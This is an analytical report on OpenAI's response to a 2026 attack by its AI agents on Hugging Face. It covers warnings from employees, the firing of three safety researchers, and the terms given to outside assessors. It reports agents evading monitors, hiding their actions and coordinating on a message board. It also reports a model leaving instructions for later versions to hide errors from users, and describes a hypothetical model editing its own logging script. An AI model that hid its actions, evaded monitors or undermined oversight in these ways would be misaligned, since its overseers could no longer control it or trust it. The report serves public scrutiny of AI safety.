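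Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team together, left the company in May 2024. Leike said that his disagreements with the company's leaders had "reached a breaking point". OpenAI dissolved the team, which had worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. Later that month it created the Safety and Security Committee, led by Taylor, fellow director Nicole Seligman, and Altman himself (Fung, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt*). Because Altman helped lead the committee, it provided little oversight of him.

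Altman left the committee that September, when OpenAI gave it authority to delay releases. The conditions of the company's 2025 restructuring preserved the committee's role. OpenAI lost several of its leading safety advocates as a result of the old board's defeat, but it afterward gained a committee with at least one formal power.

### Ignored warnings, then a pause

Some months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say no new security measures followed. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), who saw the messages, reported the exchange on 29 September in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough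 About Security*.

Their article covers how OpenAI's own people had handled the risk, which the company had kept out of METR's inquiry. It is reasonably good evidence because it rests on documents as well as anonymous sources. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for them, and he did not deny that the emails existed. But the article gives no exact dates and quotes very little of the messages, so it is hard to judge how specific the warnings were. A security-minded employee could complain of "not enough monitoring" at almost any company, but the complaint turned out to describe OpenAI's problem well, because the agents had a message board for weeks before anyone with authority understood what it was.

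The two employees were right, but that did not help them at first. When Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI about the breach, its reply of 31 August left out the warnings, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders could use the emails only after reporters had seen them.

Other staff went public sooner. In July, after the breach, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8–10% of staff at the leading developers. She and two colleagues later wrote that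 394 of them worked at OpenAI. No independent count seems to exist. OpenAI had several thousand employees by 2026, so 394 was a sizeable minority but far below the 97% of 2023.

METR and Redwood's report in late August gave staff with safety concerns a better argument. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, said reading it was a shock. He resigned days later, warning publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. Staff at one company thus gained influence from an incident at another.

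Safety advocates also gained a seat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the organisation from which METR grew, joined the board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, stressing that these were subjective beliefs. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He did not endorse OpenAI's practices, and asked people to judge developers by behaviour they could verify from outside. A company in a hurry seems unlikely to have chosen such a director before the summer of 2026, though the breach may not be why OpenAI chose him.

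Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet, and that a review of old records had found similar cases nobody had noticed. It paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its researchers had raised security concerns.

The pause is the clearest sign that the balance had shifted. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had put a release date ahead of employees' worries about monitoring, but in September it gave researchers' worries priority over a release. State and federal officials had opened investigations by then, so it is unclear how much the researchers would have achieved alone. The executives who ordered the pause can also end it. On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep it in place until independent oversight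 exists. Agreeing would turn the executives' choice into a commitment that outsiders could hold them to.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, as the two employees had wanted. On the day of the Democrats' letter, it said that when it replayed the records of the July attack, its new monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. That is encouraging, but detecting an attack is easier for engineers who already know what it looked like than it was for the staff who missed it.

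Not every change favoured safety staff. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had, at the end of July, disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), both sides accept that separate leaders now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The dispute is over whether the company broke up its main team for catastrophic risk within weeks of its worst incident or only changed some reporting lines.

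### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the end of September. The fullest account, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article), describes a quarrel over the future design of AI models that became entangled with the inquiry into the breach.

Researchers catch some misbehaviour by reading models' written reasoning, as METR did after the attack. In summer 2026, people at several companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Balesni and Korbak had co-led a 2025 paper, with Wang among the co-authors, that urged the industry to keep models' reasoning readable. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the new designs. Balesni posted a link to it for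 about two dozen colleagues, including Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist.

By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt, and gave him a copy after removing company secrets.

Meanwhile, Greenblatt was helping METR investigate the breach, and OpenAI made Korbak its technical contact for the inquiry. The two exchanged messages on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

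On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff called in several people, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies having leaked anything confidential to The Information.

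Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of the article, which they said had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts under clear written rules.

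OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they wrote that the three fired researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described, and that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI went further in an internal memo, saying it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations.

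The two sides disagree on almost everything else:

- **The reason for the dismissals.** Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was the way he communicated with METR, and gave him no details. In the post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says he believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI says the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator and happened more than once.
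- **The rules.** The letter describes policies for the breach inquiry as still developing while Korbak worked on it. OpenAI calls its policies clear.
- **Signal.** OpenAI says it had not approved the app, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages ordinary security practice.
- **The executive's inbox.** Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, asked the company to remove it, and reported opening one sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

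Outsiders can be fairly sure that OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety researchers after its security staff examined their phones, and that two of the three had worked on the inquiry into the company's worst incident. Nobody outside OpenAI has established what information it thinks they mishandled, who received it, or whether their views on safety affected the decision. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct without giving specifics.

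Some of the disagreement may be over what "mishandling" means. The researchers deny sharing secrets, while OpenAI accuses them of "mishandling" information, which could mean using an unapproved app even if no secret got out. Both statements might be true, in which case the dismissals would look harsh but not necessarily dishonest.

OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of public criticism, which counts against a purely political explanation. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what the company did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI also apparently kept the hundreds of others who had signed the pacing letter. But the three had been central to almost everything safety advocates had recently achieved there, and dismissing them together without written reasons was bound to look like a warning. thezvi accepts that OpenAI may have had good reasons it cannot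 easily share, but argues that only believable signals, such as ones that require a sacrifice, will now persuade its employees that they can speak freely. Clear rules on contact with outsiders would be one such signal, and the company could issue them without discussing the dismissals.

### Did the incident make OpenAI more secretive?

Some of the evidence fits the hypothesis that incidents strengthen people who want fewer outsiders to have access to information. Security investigators decided whose phones to examine. Legal advisers had reportedly helped to resist a wider inquiry after the German wiki episode, though OpenAI denies this. OpenAI later restricted which employees its outside assessors could talk to freely.

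However, the leak that started the investigation concerned the design of a commercial product. OpenAI would have wanted to find the source of the leak even if no agent had attacked Hugging Face, and it had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for alleged leaking in 2024. Anthropic, which has promised METR employee-like access, also withholds model architectures from METR because of the risk of leaks. Glaese, the executive who most clearly pressed for limits on METR's access, was in charge of research and safety. So competition explains much of the secrecy, and not everyone who wanted it worked in security or law.

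The summer did not obviously raise the standing of OpenAI's security leaders either. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, which made them natural people to blame. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, and later apologised. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

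The hypothesis holds up better in a narrower form. The breach brought outsiders into OpenAI at short notice, and employees such as Korbak had to work closely with them under improvised rules that left unclear what was allowed. When the company later investigated a leak, those contacts made the employees suspects. Official access for outsiders increased over the year, from METR's six days in the summer to agreements with four assessors in November. But informal contact between staff and outsiders probably became riskier, and assessors with official access may learn less than those whom worried employees are willing to call.

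### Whistleblower law and the silence of the committees

The law gave the three researchers little protection for talking to METR or Redwood. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, wrote that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who disclose information to the government, law enforcement or their own company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Nolan (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* and reaches the same conclusion about this case.

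SB 53 protects staff who handle serious risks from retaliation for what they report to their superiors. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Korbak had raised concerns inside the company about monitoring for months, so any claim would be stronger if based on those reports than on his messages to Greenblatt.

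It would still be difficult to win. The report must concern either a breach of the statute or a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and a design that might one day make models harder to monitor is a rather indirect danger of that kind.

Bullock thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety groups at all. He has a point, since almost anyone can set up a safety group, and some would gladly receive a rival's secrets. But a company that invites an evaluator to investigate an incident has already decided to trust that evaluator with sensitive material. Lawmakers could limit protection to what employees tell an invited evaluator about the incident. That would cover much of what an inquiry needs without letting employees choose which outsiders to tell.

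Contracts can discourage even legally protected disclosures. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate OpenAI's allegedly restrictive non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

The 20 House Democrats quickly took up the dismissals. They asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. But as members of the minority party, they cannot issue subpoenas on their own. California's Attorney General, who can, sued OpenAI in November and blamed the breach on an "internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent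 Attacks* (2026) reports. No court has yet tested that allegation.

The researchers had addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI. None of the three seems to have replied publicly. The published answer came from research leaders, who were part of the management that the researchers had asked these bodies to oversee. The committee may have looked into the dismissals privately, and personnel matters are a fair reason for discretion. But it could have announced a review without discussing the individuals, which would have reassured people considering whether to speak up.

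### What each side could call on

| Faction | What it controlled | Outside support | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors, 2023 | The legal power to dismiss the chief executive | Very little | One of four seats and a review by a law firm |
| Altman and the staff, 2023 | The work that OpenAI depended on | Microsoft and other investors | Altman's job and, after the review, his seat on the board |
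| Safety researchers, 2026 | Knowledge of the models and of what had gone wrong | METR, Redwood, reporters and members of Congress | A pause, better monitoring and promises about assessors, but not three leading colleagues |
| Executives, 2026 | Training, releases, jobs and access to records | Little needed | All of those powers, under closer outside scrutiny |

The safety researchers of 2026, who had almost no formal power but had a very public incident, probably achieved more than the directors of 2023, who had formal power but no such incident. The researchers gained most on measures that let executives keep control, such as monitoring and a pause that the company could lift. They gained least on who may talk to outsiders, where a concession would have meant giving up some control.

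A threat to resign would not have worked for the pacing letter's signatories as it did for Altman's supporters. Executives fear resignations only if they need the people who resign. OpenAI's business would have stopped if most of its staff had left in 2023, but training can continue for some time after safety researchers leave, with fewer objections. The signatories could also hardly have threatened to take the same work to a rival, because their letter asked the government to slow the whole industry.

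Safety researchers who leave therefore have to rely on the public to make their departure hurt the company. Leike's criticisms in May 2024 drew wide coverage, but OpenAI dissolved his team and announced that month that it had begun training its next model. Coxon was much less prominent when he left Anthropic in September 2026, but within days two chief executives had endorsed slowing down. Coxon's readers had just learned what roughly 700 OpenAI agents had done to Hugging Face, whereas Leike had asked people to take his word about the danger.

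## Outside assessors admitted by agreement

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access an employee has. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, offering what he called "employee-like access", according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. No law required either promise, but news of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, and the promises were easy to make. Two months after Altman's promise, OpenAI announced contracts with four assessors that gave them much less access than an employee has.

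Both companies had invited outsiders in before. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside tests can confirm the company's safety claims, guard against blind spots and build trust. At Anthropic, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published that work in March 2026, months before the summer's scandals. But an outsider who tests a model or a monitor learns much less than an employee, who can also find out how colleagues trained the model, what went wrong and what they decided to do about it.

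### A trial during the summer

On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its agents' part in the breach, METR and Redwood Research began a separate review of how the company monitors its own agents. Each sent one researcher, and the two stayed until 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and the devices it issued to them never left the building.

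The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Another might have let agents running in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, get around security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not checked this.

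So a small team with narrow access can find serious faults, but the public learned little about them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October. They could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed from it.

The start date also suggests that the parties had arranged the exercise before anyone outside knew whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. The breach probably brought forward a kind of assessment that OpenAI was already trying out.

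### What METR thought an assessor would need

In October METR published a proposal for assessing whether a developer's models behave as the developer intends. Mother Jones describes it as an attempt at a comprehensive method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a company's agents. METR wanted access to code and infrastructure, including training code and the company's simulation tools, to run independent experiments on unreleased models. Ideally, this access would be "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face breach.

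METR's wording makes Altman's phrase specific enough to use. "Employee-like" alone could mean almost anything, because OpenAI's employees range from receptionists to the chief scientist. METR compares the assessor with the employee who would study the same question, which still lets a company withhold customer records or business plans that the question doesn't involve.

Apollo Research had made a similar case for looking at training. It studies whether AI models scheme, or covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend, and it argued that tests of a finished model will not be enough to detect this. It said an assessor should also see checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), the tasks the model practised on, its attempts at them and the rewards it received. Apollo also wanted to examine how the developer had responded to warning signs. METR had no access to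 this last kind of information in its summer inquiry into the breach.

### The four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A dash in the table marks a detail that neither ITPro nor Mother Jones reports.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
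| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Staff | Six | — | Number not announced; OpenAI approves each person | — |
| Systems visible | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and data, training results, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Internal models and systems, described only as "deep access" |
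| Employees | Those OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | — | Researchers OpenAI has approved | — |
| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | Lessons as the work proceeds |
| OpenAI's power to refuse or redact | May withhold for technical, security or intellectual property reasons; may redact confidential evidence | May redact confidential information; other limits depend on "agreed access" | Decides requests for more access; may redact non-public information | May redact confidential information |

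Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

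A clean record of internal use proves little if a model can plan without leaving readable traces.

Apollo's access comes fairly close to what Apollo had said an assessor of training should see. It includes records of OpenAI's interventions during training, which may show how staff responded to warning signs. But UA.News reports that the access covers only agreed claims and particular models and periods. If a clue points to a model the access doesn't cover, Apollo has to ask before following it.

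METR will study a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, and it will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The study will partly fill a gap in METR's summer inquiry, when METR could not examine how the agents' misbehaviour had arisen in training. However, the run may have little to do with the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but have not settled its scope.

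OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that the first assessment is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, called the scope extremely narrow in a comment that thezvi quotes, although he thinks all four collaborations are reasonable as a first step. Starting with the largest run is sensible, but if METR finds a fault there, it will not be able to establish whether OpenAI's other models share it.

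**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

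A dispute over access or redactions goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, Transluce can go to the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report. This gives outsiders a recognised route to directors who can delay a release.

Transluce's worst restriction is that it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps in-house, though it will examine at least one, with access to the model's raw reasoning. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model of this kind. If Transluce discovered that OpenAI's tests had missed similar tendencies in another unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public or the next potential victim. The committee can delay releases, but that power would be of little use if OpenAI never meant to release the model.

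**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, working out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. To thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. It may make models safer, but it won't give outsiders much of a check on OpenAI. The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is decent evidence that Goodfire wants to stay independent, although it is unusual for a client to have recently tried to buy its auditor.

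### When an employee tells Apollo something important

Under the agreement, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently.

An engineer on OpenAI's approved list tells an Apollo assessor that a model in training once edited the script that recorded its actions. The engineer's team went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued training, and nobody wrote a report. The incident bears directly on whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, but Apollo can't publish it yet.

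Apollo asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the episode, Apollo may report it, although OpenAI can redact confidential details such as how the script worked. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because the finding is unfavourable.

If OpenAI declines, Apollo can search the training records itself. If they show that the run jumped back two days, and a transcript from just before the jump contains the altered script, Apollo has established the fact without relying on the engineer's word or OpenAI's confirmation. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the transcript from the report as confidential. Apollo could then keep its conclusion and explain that readers cannot see all the evidence for it.

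But the episode may have involved a model that the agreement doesn't cover. Apollo would then have only its conversation with the employee. It could write that OpenAI had declined to provide an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would learn that an employee had told Apollo something OpenAI would not confirm, but they probably wouldn't learn what it was.

If the engineer were not on the approved list, the assessor would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with her, and she might well decide to say nothing.

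Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because the engineer could have misremembered or mistaken a planned test for a real attempt. Journalists also seek confirmation before publishing a serious claim, but they could get it from a second employee. For Apollo, a second conversation would presumably fall under the same restriction. The request itself could also expose the engineer if only a few people knew about the episode. Staff have reason to think about that risk after the three safety researchers were dismissed.

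The rule does help outsiders in one way, because an attestation is a formal company statement, and OpenAI would find a false one much harder to explain away than an engineer's casual remark.

### How far this falls short of an employee's access

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that conversations with employees help an assessor find blind spots, but that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to them. She also objected that none of the four could read OpenAI's Slack.

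Two employees had emailed executives before the breach to warn them about poor monitoring, which supports her view. An assessor who can read training records but not messages between staff could miss such a warning unless one of the employees who sent it was on the approved list and chose to mention it.

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important gap in what they cover. METR's summer inquiry could not examine the decisions of OpenAI's staff, and none of the four has a mandate to do so now, so they will learn a good deal about OpenAI's models but less about its management.

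Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, and that it set different terms for each. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The first objection is sound. Different terms are easier to defend, since a study of training needs different records from a review of tests, but they make it hard for readers to tell whether an assessor lacked something because the work didn't require it or because OpenAI refused.

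OpenAI replied that there is no standard yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it has a procedure for confirming what assessors learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

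The access to checkpoints and raw reasoning is indeed deep by past standards. The argument about standards is less convincing, because OpenAI had drafts to choose from. METR had published its proposal the month before, and Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists two posts from early November, one on principles for embedded evaluations and one on the persistent, deep access they require. The AI Evaluator Forum also has a standard for documenting the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce will use it. None of these was binding. Altman had also set his own standard in September.

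Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, says outside auditors were bargaining for small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He says he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. His former colleague Tomek Korbak now calls the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back quietly. Both men have a grievance against the company, but Transluce, which has none, also writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

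OpenAI has not said it is withdrawing the pledge. Its announcement instead connects the agreements to the White House accord it signed in late September, and thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy that accord.

The agreements improve on the summer exercise in one way, by letting both Apollo and Transluce describe the limits on their work. METR and Redwood could not reveal OpenAI's redactions on their own. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the agreement.

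Apollo seems to have used the right quickly. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered the pilot too limited for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and its article doesn't make clear whether OpenAI cut back access after signing or Apollo was objecting to the original terms. In November, according to UA.News, Apollo had called the same pilot an ambitious first step. If the later report is accurate, Apollo's view worsened within three weeks.

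The first results will take longer. In early December Apollo was still planning its public reports, and Transluce's six weeks were only beginning.

### METR at Anthropic

METR works inside both companies, but on different terms. At OpenAI it will study one training run. At Anthropic its six embedded employees have had much the same access as the company's own risk assessors since October, except to model architecture, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings. This arrangement is much closer to what Altman promised than anything OpenAI has agreed to.

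Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, but the company had disclosed this itself and faced far less anger than OpenAI. It still gave assessors more access, so the size of the scandal does not explain the difference. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and had tested its monitoring from inside, so the two already knew how to work together. Anthropic also presents itself as the more cautious developer, and generous access supports that reputation. An incident may create pressure for outside assessment, but what a company agrees to seems to depend a good deal on its leaders and its existing relationships.

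It is too early to say what the better access has produced. METR's *Featured Research* includes an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but it is dated 22 September, before the six employees started. NPR cites a recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models as an example of what outside evaluators have contributed, but does not say who wrote it. Until METR publishes findings from its work inside Anthropic, readers have only a description of the terms, which Anthropic can change when the agreement ends.

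### Why access tends to narrow

A company gets most of the credit for inviting assessors when it announces the plan, before it takes on the work and risk of hosting them. Engineers then have to answer questions and prepare records, and security staff have to supervise visitors. Executives worry that assessors will take what they learn to a rival. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has sections on secure on-site work, conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which presumably restrict where assessors can work afterwards. A company facing a lawsuit also has to consider that an assessor's report could become evidence against it.

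Each restriction on assessors' access has a plausible justification, and few members of the public will notice the difference between "employee-like access" and access to selected models. A reporter or legislator may ask about that difference while an incident is in the news, but months later, mostly the company's lawyers and the assessors are still arguing over it.

The assessors bargain from a weak position because they cannot do their work without access. METR lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish weights that anyone can download.

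This dependence can affect what an assessor writes. In its report on early 2026, METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies that took part. One reader pointed to a footnote in which METR admits it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and took this as a sign of the structural limits of voluntary evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, and it has asked for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and the public. With such standards, an assessor would no longer have to use up goodwill to obtain each record.

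The events at OpenAI fit this explanation only in part. Access widened while attention was greatest, when METR's two days in the summer became six. But OpenAI announced its narrower November terms in the same week that California sued it, so attention had hardly faded. Altman may instead have promised more than his company had ever considered giving. The next few months will be a better test. OpenAI and Transluce plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. If that assessment shrinks or never happens, and the second METR study also lapses, fading attention will look like the better explanation.

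### Why a company might keep access wide

A favourable report helps a developer only if readers believe the assessor could have published an unfavourable one. Customers, investors and officials already have the company's own assurances. They learn something new from an outsider who chose what to examine, saw the relevant records and was free to describe any requests the company refused.

Wide access also helps the company find its own faults. In three weeks, two visitors found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, which OpenAI then fixed. It would presumably rather hear about such weaknesses from METR than from a victim, as happened with Hugging Face. A developer whose assessors vouch for their access also has a better answer to legislators who want to make access compulsory.

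These benefits are largest for a company that expects good results. A company that suspects its assessors will find something serious may limit their access, since a complaint about access would embarrass it less than the finding. The right to describe those limits makes this choice more embarrassing, because the assessor can tell readers which questions it could not answer and why.

An assessor can also leave. OpenAI has four, so it could lose one and continue with the others, and might hope the public would see the departure as a dispute over terms. But if Apollo left and published its reasons, METR and Transluce would have to explain why they had stayed.

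## Regulators and attorneys general using powers they already hold

After an incident, officials can use powers they already hold without waiting for a new law or the company's agreement. California officials did so when they took Cruise's driverless taxis off the road in 2023 and when they sued OpenAI in November 2026. An agency can suspend a permit, and an attorney general can sue under a general law against deception or public harm. An official whose consent a company needs for a transaction can attach conditions to that consent, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did when OpenAI restructured in 2025. These powers differ in how quickly they work, how much officials learn by using them and what they can make a company do.

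### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors controlled, ran driverless taxis. It needed permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. On 10 August 2023 the commission let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise complied.

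On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's staff met officials the next day. According to the DMV, the staff showed it video that ended when the car first stopped and didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting.

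On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, effective immediately, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The same day, the commission suspended the permit it had issued. Cruise could still test cars in California with a person at the wheel. Two days later, it stopped driverless operations across the country, including in Texas, which required no such permit.

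### What Cruise's staff knew

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with officials. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. Their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meeting with officials on 3 October.

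The staff who attended the meetings had planned to play the full video and let officials draw their own conclusions. In some meetings a poor internet connection kept the officials from seeing it properly, and the staff did not tell them what they had missed. In its statements to the press, Cruise blamed the human driver and left out the dragging. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards government, but did not conclude that anyone had set out to deceive regulators.

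The original error was a software fault in a rare kind of crash, and another driver caused the first collision. Cruise did not disclose the dragging, a second-order transgression that gave the DMV its other ground for suspension.

Cruise chose and paid Quinn Emanuel, so the firm was no more independent of Cruise than METR was of OpenAI. But the firm's lawyers could establish which employees knew what and when, a subject OpenAI excluded from METR's work. Cruise had a strong reason to allow this, because it could not put driverless cars back on California's roads until it convinced officials who no longer believed it, and federal prosecutors were also investigating.

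Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, resigned in November 2023, and his co-founder Daniel Kan left a day later. In December the company dismissed nine executives and about 900 other employees, roughly a quarter of its staff.

Penalties took longer:

- **June 2024.** The Public Utilities Commission approved a settlement of $112,500, with extra reporting on collisions and stalled cars.
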